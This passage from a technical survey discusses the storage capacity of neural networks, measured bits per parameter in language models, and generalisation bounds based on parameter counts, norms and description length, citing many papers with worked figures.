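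The capacity is twice the VC dimension because the unit has to produce only one typical labelling instead of all of them. No class can store many more random labels than twice its VC dimension, because the exact form of the counting lemma shows that a class of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most half of all labellings of $2V+1$ points. Upper bounds on $V$ therefore also limit storage. The lower bounds on $V$ do not imply similar lower bounds on storage, because Maass's lookup table and the digit-extraction networks work on specially chosen inputs.

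### A hidden layer of threshold units

Most exact results concern treelike networks, in which each of $m$ hidden units receives a separate subset of the inputs. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the hidden outputs, so only the hidden units' weights can be adjusted.

Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin studied hidden layers of threshold units with a fixed output rule in *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989). For a fully connected layer with $d$ inputs and $m$ units, they proved an upper bound on capacity of order $dm\log m$, or $\log m$ per weight. For a treelike network, counting labellings unit by unit gives the Baum-Haussler inequality again, $2^r\le emr$, where $r is now the number of random examples per weight. At $m=1{,}024$, $r$ is at most 15.4.

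In the late 1980s, the statistical physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida calculated the volume of all weight settings that fit the sample, which shrinks as $n$ grows and vanishes at the capacity. They used the replica method to estimate the average logarithm of this volume over random samples. The method averages the $k$-th power of the volume for whole numbers $k$ and extrapolates to $k=0$, a step without a general justification. The simplest version, called replica symmetric, also assumes that any two solutions are about equally similar, and it overestimates the capacity if the solutions form separate clusters.

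This happened with the majority vote. Early calculations gave a capacity of $\sqrt{72m/\pi}$, which is 153 at $m=1{,}024$, ten times the proven limit. In 1995 Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, counted the patterns of hidden outputs instead. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples per weight. For large $m$, the logarithm of the number of patterns that matter, divided by the number of weights, is about

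$$\log m-\alpha\log2\quad\text{(parity)},\qquad \log m-\frac{\pi^2\alpha^2}{256}\quad\text{(majority)}.$$

The parity rule outputs the product of the hidden signs. The capacity is the $\alpha$ at which the expression reaches zero, which is $\log_2m$ for parity and $\tfrac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\log m}$ for the majority vote. With the same hidden units, the capacity for random labels therefore grows as the full logarithm of $m$ under parity but only as its square root under the majority vote.

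The majority formula is reliable only for very wide networks. At $m=3$ it gives 5.3, while a direct replica estimate gives about 3. The majority formula falls below the parity formula only when $m$ exceeds about 260,000.

Monasson and Zecchina argued that their results become exact as $m$ grows, but they checked this within the replica method, so both formulas are predictions. The Mitchison-Durbin bound is a theorem. After more than 30 years without rigorous progress, Mihailo Stojnic's *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* (2023) proved upper bounds for the majority vote that are tighter than Mitchison-Durbin for up to five hidden units. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (2023) then improved on both earlier bounds at every odd width. These are all upper bounds, so they cannot show that the capacity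 grows with $m$.

### Why the capacity levels off for ReLUs

In *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* (2019), Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina repeated the replica calculation with ReLUs in the hidden layer. The capacity approached a finite limit as the width grew, though they had expected it to keep growing, as it does for threshold units.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, traced the difference to the jump in the threshold function. If we rotate one unit's weight vector by 0.01 radians, a threshold unit with outputs $\pm1$ flips on about 0.3% of random inputs, and its output changes by 0.013 in mean square. For a ReLU the change is only 0.00005. A rotation ten times smaller reduces the threshold unit's mean-square change by a factor of 10 and the ReLU's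 by a factor of 100. Two threshold networks with nearly equal weights can therefore still label many examples differently, whereas two such ReLU networks rarely do.

For an activation $g$ and a standard Gaussian input $z$, their replica-symmetric estimate in the limit of infinite width is

$$\alpha=\frac{2\,\mathbb E[g'(z)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(z)]}.$$

For a ReLU the numerator is 1 and the variance is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1\pi)$, which gives 2.93. This is too high, because the solutions again form clusters. Baldassi and colleagues first reported a corrected value of 2.92. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found 2.66, and Baldassi and colleagues traced the 2.92 to a badly initialised solver.

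*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) allowed for clusters within clusters, down to 100 levels. *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024) reached almost the same values without using replicas.

| Activation | Replica-symmetric formula | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 |
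| Hyperbolic tangent | 2.356 | 2.305 |
| Error function | 2.451 | 2.373 |
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.650 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 3.367 |

The quadratic estimate comes from Stojnic, whose value for the ReLU is 2.653. In *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024), he proved the linear value for every width. He has also proved upper bounds for ReLU and quadratic units at even widths. No one has proved the figure of 2.650, which Annesi and colleagues obtained by extrapolating to the capacity with an unproven scaling law.

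The scale of the weights can reintroduce a logarithm. If we replace $g(z)$ by $g(Bz)$ with a sigmoid $g$, the hidden units get steeper and the formula's value grows in proportion to $B$. But Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that after the first correction for clusters, the capacity grows at most like the logarithm of that value, and so at most like $\log B$. The weight scale makes no difference for ReLUs, as with the VC dimension.

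These calculations are for networks with one hidden layer. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) extends the replica approach from treelike to fully connected networks with general activations, but it is also limited to one hidden layer.

### Storing facts instead of binary labels

A label that selects one of many outputs carries more than one bit, and it may then be better to measure capacity in bits. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, study a $d\times d$ matrix that stores $n$ facts, such as the country of each of $n$ cities. Every input and every output is a random vector. The matrix maps an input to a vector whose inner product with the correct output has to exceed its inner product with each of the other $n-1$ outputs. The largest possible $n$ satisfies

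$$n\log n\approx\tfrac12d^2 .$$

At $d=1{,}024$ this is about 49,000 facts for a million weights. The number of facts per weight falls as the matrix grows, because each fact has to outscore more competitors. But each fact carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so the logarithm cancels when capacity is measured in bits, and the matrix stores $1/(2\log 2)\approx 0.72$ bits per weight at any large size.

Giorlandino and colleagues derived the threshold with the replica method, and later proved it, for a version in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. Barnfield and coauthors proved it for the original problem. Replacing the matrix with a product of two matrices with a hidden width of $d/4$ halves the number of parameters, but the memory can store 62% as many bits. That is 0.89 bits per parameter, so a second linear layer does not bring a large gain.

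Counting sign patterns with Warren's theorem gives a weaker upper limit. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses this method for a linear output layer that must rank a random set of words highest, and obtains a limit of order $p\log p$ bits. For the memory above, the same method would give a limit of order $\log p$ bits per weight. The proven value is 0.72 bits per weight, so the logarithm is an artefact of the counting method in this case.

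### Bits per parameter in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small GPT-2-style transformers on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times11=704$ bits that no model could predict from a general rule. A trained model can be used to encode its training data in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences for each model until this saving stopped growing, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

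They trained each model for a million steps, with five random seeds for each dataset size. The next table gives the capacity in bits per parameter at 16-bit precision:

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The mean is 3.51, and the main estimate of 3.6 comes from a fit across models. A factor of $L$ would make the last row eight times as large as the first, but the last row's average is slightly lower than the first's.

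A logarithmic factor is harder to exclude because $\log p$ rises by only 39% from the smallest model to the largest, even though the number of parameters $p$ rises 85-fold, from 80,000 to 6.9 million. Capacity per parameter fell by 7% between these two models. It rose with width in the eight-layer models and fell with width in the one-layer models. The table of token vectors also accounts for about 82% of the parameters in the smallest model but 8% in the largest, and these parameters and the rest may not store labels equally well.

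Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the mean capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues point out that all these figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could store, since training may not find the best weights.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using synthetic facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. The figure was nearly the same for all the architectures they tried. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with that of Morris and colleagues to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

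A later measurement falls below that range. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 to attach one random label to each four-token sequence. Capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of parameters, but at 0.785 bits per parameter. The constant evidently varies even among small transformers. The two experiments on random data differ in task, architectural details and training, so it is unclear why one figure is more than four times the other.

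Song and Ye also found that a model needs about $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy when the data fill a fraction $f$ of its measured capacity. This is about 37 passes at $f=0.1$ and 3,100 at $f=0.5$, which is close to the largest fraction they tested. If the trend continued up to $f=1$, it would take about 800,000 passes, so a measured capacity may partly depend on when the experimenter stopped training.

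### A thousand weights for a million labels

In theory, much smaller networks can store as many labels. Baum's networks, which have one hidden layer of threshold units, store about one label per weight for any inputs in general position. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, note that four times as many ReLUs can fit arbitrary real-valued labels.

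Deeper networks need fewer weights to store the same number of labels. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough to store any labels for $n$ inputs that are not too close together, and $n/L$ are enough if the depth is limited to $L\le\sqrt n$. The upper bound on the VC dimension implies that neither number can be much smaller. So the factor $L$ in that bound remains for random inputs, provided that we may choose the weights freely.

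The logarithmic factors are large, however. In the version that Kim and colleagues restate, the network has width 12 and a depth of order

$$\sqrt{n\log n}+\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log n}}\,\max\{\log R,\log C\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $R$ grows with $n$, the input dimension and the closeness of the inputs. For a million random points on the unit sphere in 1,024 dimensions, with all hidden constants set to 1, this gives about 13,000 layers and two million parameters. Baum's shallow network needs only about half as many. At a billion points the deep network needs about 73 million parameters, or one for every 14 labels.

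The weights also have to be very precise. A billion random binary labels contain a billion bits, which the network can store only in its weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that any network with far fewer parameters than labels needs such high precision. In the example with a billion points, the formula allows more than 300,000 bits for a single weight. With 32-bit weights, $\sqrt n$ parameters hold at most $32\sqrt n$ bits, which is less than $n$ when $n$ exceeds 1,024.

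At the opposite extreme, every weight is a single bit, either 1 or $-1$, and a network usually can't store more than one random label per weight. Baldassi and colleagues predict 0.95 labels per weight for wide treelike networks of threshold units and 0.90 for ReLUs. Even for threshold units, the number of labels per weight no longer grows with $m$.

### Why training may not use the extra digits

The single sine wave from the section on smooth classes shows why it is hard to find weights that store random labels by gradient descent. We could write down the right $\theta$ because we knew which digit controlled which label, but gradient descent has to reach it by small steps. With ten inputs, correcting the label at $x=8^{-10}$ can require moving $\theta$ so far that the label at $x=1/8$ flips more than 100 million times on the way. The slope of the loss at the current $\theta$ therefore gives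 almost no information about where the solution lies. Networks that extract digits one after another have the same difficulty, since each layer amplifies the remaining digits and makes the output more sensitive to the stored weight.

Training also adds noise to the weights through random batches and rounding, which would destroy the last digits first. A solution can survive this noise only if moderate changes in the weights leave the labels unchanged, in which case the labels cannot depend on many digits of each weight. Baldassi and colleagues found that with one-bit weights, nearly all solutions are isolated, but there are rare regions where solutions are dense, and algorithms tend to end up there. The need to survive noise may also be why 16 extra bits of precision gave the language models only a third of a bit more capacity.

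Gradient descent falls short even where the best solutions do not need large weights. Annesi and colleagues used it to train treelike networks of 100 ReLUs, with up to 4,000 weights, on random labels. The transition from success to failure became sharper as the networks grew, but it stayed clearly below 2.65 examples per weight. They leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

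## Bounds set against trained networks

In the largest experiment on how the generalisation gap relates to the number of parameters, deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps, whereas larger networks would have larger gaps if the number of parameters determined them. Most of the bounds that give informative numbers for large trained networks use the length of a description of the network rather than its number of parameters.

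### Deeper networks with smaller gaps

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Repeated runs and a second image data set brought the total to more than 10,000 trained networks. Every run stopped at about the same low training loss, with training accuracy almost always above 99%, so the gap between training and test error is practically the test error. By their specifications, the networks had between half a million and 47 million parameters ($p$) for 50,000 training images ($n$), so $\sqrt{p/n}$ ranged from 3 to 31.

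To test a measure of capacity, they took pairs of networks and scored a pair $+1$ if the network with the larger measure also had the larger gap, and $-1$ if it had the smaller one. The average score is Kendall's rank correlation. The first two columns below use only pairs that differ in depth alone or in width alone:

| Measure | Depth | Width | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.175 |
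| VC dimension bound | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.251 |
| Operator-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.537 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.373 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 |
| The gap itself, with random errors of 2 percentage points | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.714 |

A correlation of −0.909 means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of pairs. The wider network had the smaller gap in only about 59% of pairs.

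The first two rows match for depth and for width because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. The formulas $p$, $p\log p$ and $pL\log p$ all increase with depth, so all would score −0.909. Such an experiment can't show whether a logarithm belongs in the formula. The two measures can rank networks differently only when the networks differ in both depth and width. The VC bound does worse on those networks, presumably because it gives depth more weight.

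The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, then sums these products over all paths. Sharpness depends on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. This roughly reflects how many digits of each weight matter. If every weight can change by a quarter of its size without much harm, two or three binary digits per weight are roughly enough.

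Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging because a measure can do well on average and still fail badly in some cases. They tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differ in one respect, with ten random seeds per setting and 1.6 million comparisons in total. For each measure, they found at least one pair of settings where it predicted the wrong direction for every seed.

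They also found that width hardly affects the generalization gap. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width, only 328 had gaps that differed by more than the noise. For depth on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. Most of the earlier networks, unlike these, used dropout, so the strong correlations with depth may depend on how the networks were trained.

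Norm-based measures also did poorly in later tests. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm on small training sets from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while the test error barely changed. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports an overall rank correlation of −0.15 for the path norm, compared with 0.37 in the original study. Parameter counts are stable in such tests, but only because they don't depend on training.

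Results are better for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie's bound uses the distance each unit has moved from its starting weights, and they obtained values below 1 when they evaluated it on heavily overparameterised networks.

### Sixteen bits per weight

The discretisation trick counts the networks a computer can represent. With $b$ bits per weight, it limits every factor that multiplies $p$ to at most $b\log 2$, whatever the depth, width or Lipschitz constant. The digit-extraction network with 25 million parameters and 23 layers stored 56 digits in each weight, so it could not work with 16-bit weights. The rounding argument for bounded weights needed 252 digits in the running example, but 16 are enough if the machine stores only 16.

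Even with this large saving, the bound for the running example with 16-bit weights is about 12, while the largest possible gap is 1. To get a bound of 0.1 from a million examples, we would have to encode the whole network in at most 29,000 bits, or one bit for every 870 weights.

### How much depth amplifies at initialisation

The figure of 252 digits assumes a worst case in which every layer magnifies an error about a thousandfold. Errors grow much more slowly at the random weights where training starts.

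Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $m$. The weights are Gaussian with variance $2/m$, except in the output layer, where the variance is 1. Without offsets, and if the network is wide enough, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ lies with high probability between two constant multiples of

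$$\sqrt{d\,\log(eL)}.$$

Going from one hidden layer to 24 therefore roughly doubles $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, if we ignore the constants. The product of the operator norms grows much faster. A random square matrix of this kind has an operator norm of about 2.8, and the product of 24 such norms is about 69 billion. An earlier upper bound, in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), contained a factor exponential in $L$.

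The product of spectral norms is so misleading because a random ReLU layer preserves the squared length of a vector on average. Each matrix stretches only a few directions by a factor of 2.8, and these are unrelated to the directions that the next matrix stretches most.

The logarithm of the depth is necessary here, since the lower bound contains it too. The slope at any fixed input is of order $\sqrt d$ regardless of depth, but $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the largest slope over all inputs. A deeper network has more inputs at which the slopes are nearly independent, and the largest of $k$ independent Gaussian variables is of order $\sqrt{\log k}$.

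The theorem requires a width of at least order $dL^6\log(eL)$, which would be about 800 billion for the running example if the constant were 1. For networks with random offsets, the best known upper bound is of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\log m})$ for common offset distributions, and nobody knows whether the $\sqrt L$ term is needed.

The result concerns sensitivity to the input, but the same picture lets us estimate the effect of rounding the weights. If we round each weight to one of $2^b$ evenly spaced values within four standard deviations of zero, the rounding in each layer changes that layer's output by about $2.3/2^b$ of its length. Later layers preserve the size of the change on average, and changes from different layers are nearly unrelated, so the total change is about $2.3\sqrt L/2^b$. With 24 layers and ten bits, this is about 1% on a typical input. Depth therefore adds $\tfrac12\log_2L$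 bits per weight, or 2.3 bits here, whereas it accounted for most of the 252 digits in the worst case.

This doesn't lower $J$, because $J$ is a maximum over all allowed weights and the digit-extraction networks are still in the class. Random initialisation is very unlikely to land near one of them, but training could still move the weights somewhere more sensitive. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. We can round a trained network's weights and measure the effect, and compression bounds use this.

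### Charging each network for its own description

The finite-class bound gives every network the same share of the failure probability. Suppose instead that we fix a binary language for describing networks before seeing the data. Let $k(h)$ be the number of bits in the description of $h$, and let no description be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then gives $\sum_h2^{-k(h)}\le1$. If we allow each $h$ a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-k(h)}$, the total is at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

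$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{k(h)\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is small for a network with a short description, even if the network belongs to a very large class. We may choose the network after seeing the data, but we must fix the description language beforehand. The impossibility theorem of Gastpar and colleagues does not rule out such a bound, because the bound is loose for networks without a short description.

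PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to randomised classifiers. They replace $k(h)\log2$ with the relative entropy between the distribution of classifiers after training and a distribution fixed before training. This measures the information needed to get from the fixed distribution to the trained one.

Anything fixed before the sample is drawn adds nothing to the bound's complexity term. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses this for language models that grade other models' answers. The base model stays frozen, so only a small trained add-on contributes to that term.

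Describing a model often adds a logarithm to the bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes a model by $s$ features chosen from a list of $M$, and its bound contains the term $s\log(eM/s)$, which accounts for specifying which features were chosen. Specifying 1,000 features out of 100,000 takes about eight bits per feature.

The guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may perform worse than the original. Zhang and Louis examined compression bounds that Sanae Lotfi and coauthors had published for image classifiers in 2022. The compressed networks had a large training error, which rose towards the test error as the sample grew. The complexity term stayed almost flat for both an easy data set and a harder one. Zhang and Louis argued that the bounds were tight mainly because they included this large training error, and so explained little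 about why the original networks generalise.

### A bound for language models, term by term

Lotfi and coauthors computed the first informative bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the researchers let a short vector determine all changes to the starting weights. This compressed the models more than a hundredfold but made them perform much worse.

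*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts every token as an example. Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, the paper bounds a different quantity. This is the model's average loss when the next token at each position in the training text is redrawn from its true distribution, with the preceding text kept fixed. The guarantee therefore covers new continuations of the training text but not new contexts.

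Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this bound. Let $n$ be the number of training tokens, $v$ the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, and

$$\ell=\frac{k\log2+\log(1000/\delta)}{n}$$

the description length per training token. (The 1,000 is the size of a grid over which the proof optimises one parameter.) Apart from a cost for rounding the weights, the loss on redrawn tokens exceeds the training loss by at most

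$$\ell\log v+\sqrt{2\ell}+\Sigma\sqrt{\ell},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 3 bits per weight, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, so that $\ell=0.104$:

| Term | Source | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell\log v$ | The largest loss the model can suffer on one token | 1.12 |
| $\sqrt{2\ell}$ | Mixing in random guesses to keep that loss finite | 0.46 |
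| $\Sigma\sqrt\ell$, with $\Sigma=0.1$ | Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Rounding | Higher training loss with 3-bit weights | 0.10 |

The total is 1.7, or 1.8 with their rounder figures. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, which corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The guaranteed loss is then 3.7 nats, which corresponds to about 40 equally likely tokens. Random guessing among all 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is informative but loose. The main term of the older token-level bound grows like $\sqrt\ell$ and would alone be at least 2.5 nats.

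The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model was left out because the rounding failed. The bound's two main terms did not shrink as the models grew, because the number of tokens per parameter was fixed. The increase in loss from rounding and the variation of the loss did shrink, and together they came to a fraction of a nat.

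This bound contains no logarithm of the parameter count, depth, width or Lipschitz constant. In the metric entropy of ReLU networks, a worst-case calculation set the number of bits per weight, and depth contributed most to that number. Here each weight takes 3 or 4 bits, and the accuracy lost to rounding is measured on the actual network.

The logarithm of the vocabulary size remains, and it multiplies the largest term. At $\delta=0.01$, $\log(1000/\delta)$ is 11.5, which is negligible after division by billions of tokens.

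Another logarithm is hidden in $\sqrt{2\ell}$. The proof replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of each prediction by a uniform guess, which limits the loss to $\log(v/\alpha)$ and raises the training loss by at most $\log\frac1{1-\alpha}$. The best choice is $\alpha=\ell/(1+\ell)$, and the exact cost is then

$$(1+\ell)\log(1+\ell)+\ell\log(1/\ell).$$

In the example this is 0.34 instead of 0.46. Finzi and colleagues suspected that the square root was pessimistic. This calculation removes it from the smoothing term but introduces a factor $\log(1/\ell)$. The term $\Sigma\sqrt\ell$ still contains a square root.

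### A description that need not grow with the network

Rounding the weights gives a description whose length is proportional to the parameter count $p$, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead.

A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student, and the same random number generator. At each step the student generates a long list of candidate batches of text. The sender uses a second network, the teacher, trained on real data, to pick a batch so that the choice is distributed like the teacher's text. The sender transmits only the batch's position in the list, and both sides train their copies of the student on that batch. The receiver ends up with the trained student without ever receiving the teacher or the data.

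If the relative entropy between teacher and student is $r$ bits for a batch, the position takes on average at most

$$r+2\log_2(1+r)+5.21$$

bits. When the two networks nearly agree, a step costs almost nothing. The logarithm here is the price of sending a whole number of unknown size. At $r=10{,}000$ the last two terms add 32 bits.

Qiu and colleagues use this description length in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, trained on 20 characters per parameter, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character. A description using 4 bits per parameter would give a bound of at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding did no damage. To reach 0.26, the description must take less than half a bit per parameter, well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues stored with random text.

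They also held the data fixed at two billion characters and increased the model from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats, while $\sqrt{p/n}$ grew twelvefold. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, except for the smallest models. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will tend to zero. When they instead trained for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, the description kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass.

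The guarantee applies to the student, not to a model trained directly on the data, and it still covers only continuations of the training text. Transmitting a large model this way would be infeasible because the sender would have to search through about $2^r$ candidates per step. But the bound requires only that the code exists, and calculating the code's length takes a little over twice the compute of ordinary training.

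There is some evidence that description length also tracks the errors of image classifiers. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute a related quantity from the course of training alone. They prove that, for networks that nearly fit their training data, the expected value of this quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the quantity had a linear correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error, though this is not directly comparable with the rank correlations of Jiang and colleagues.
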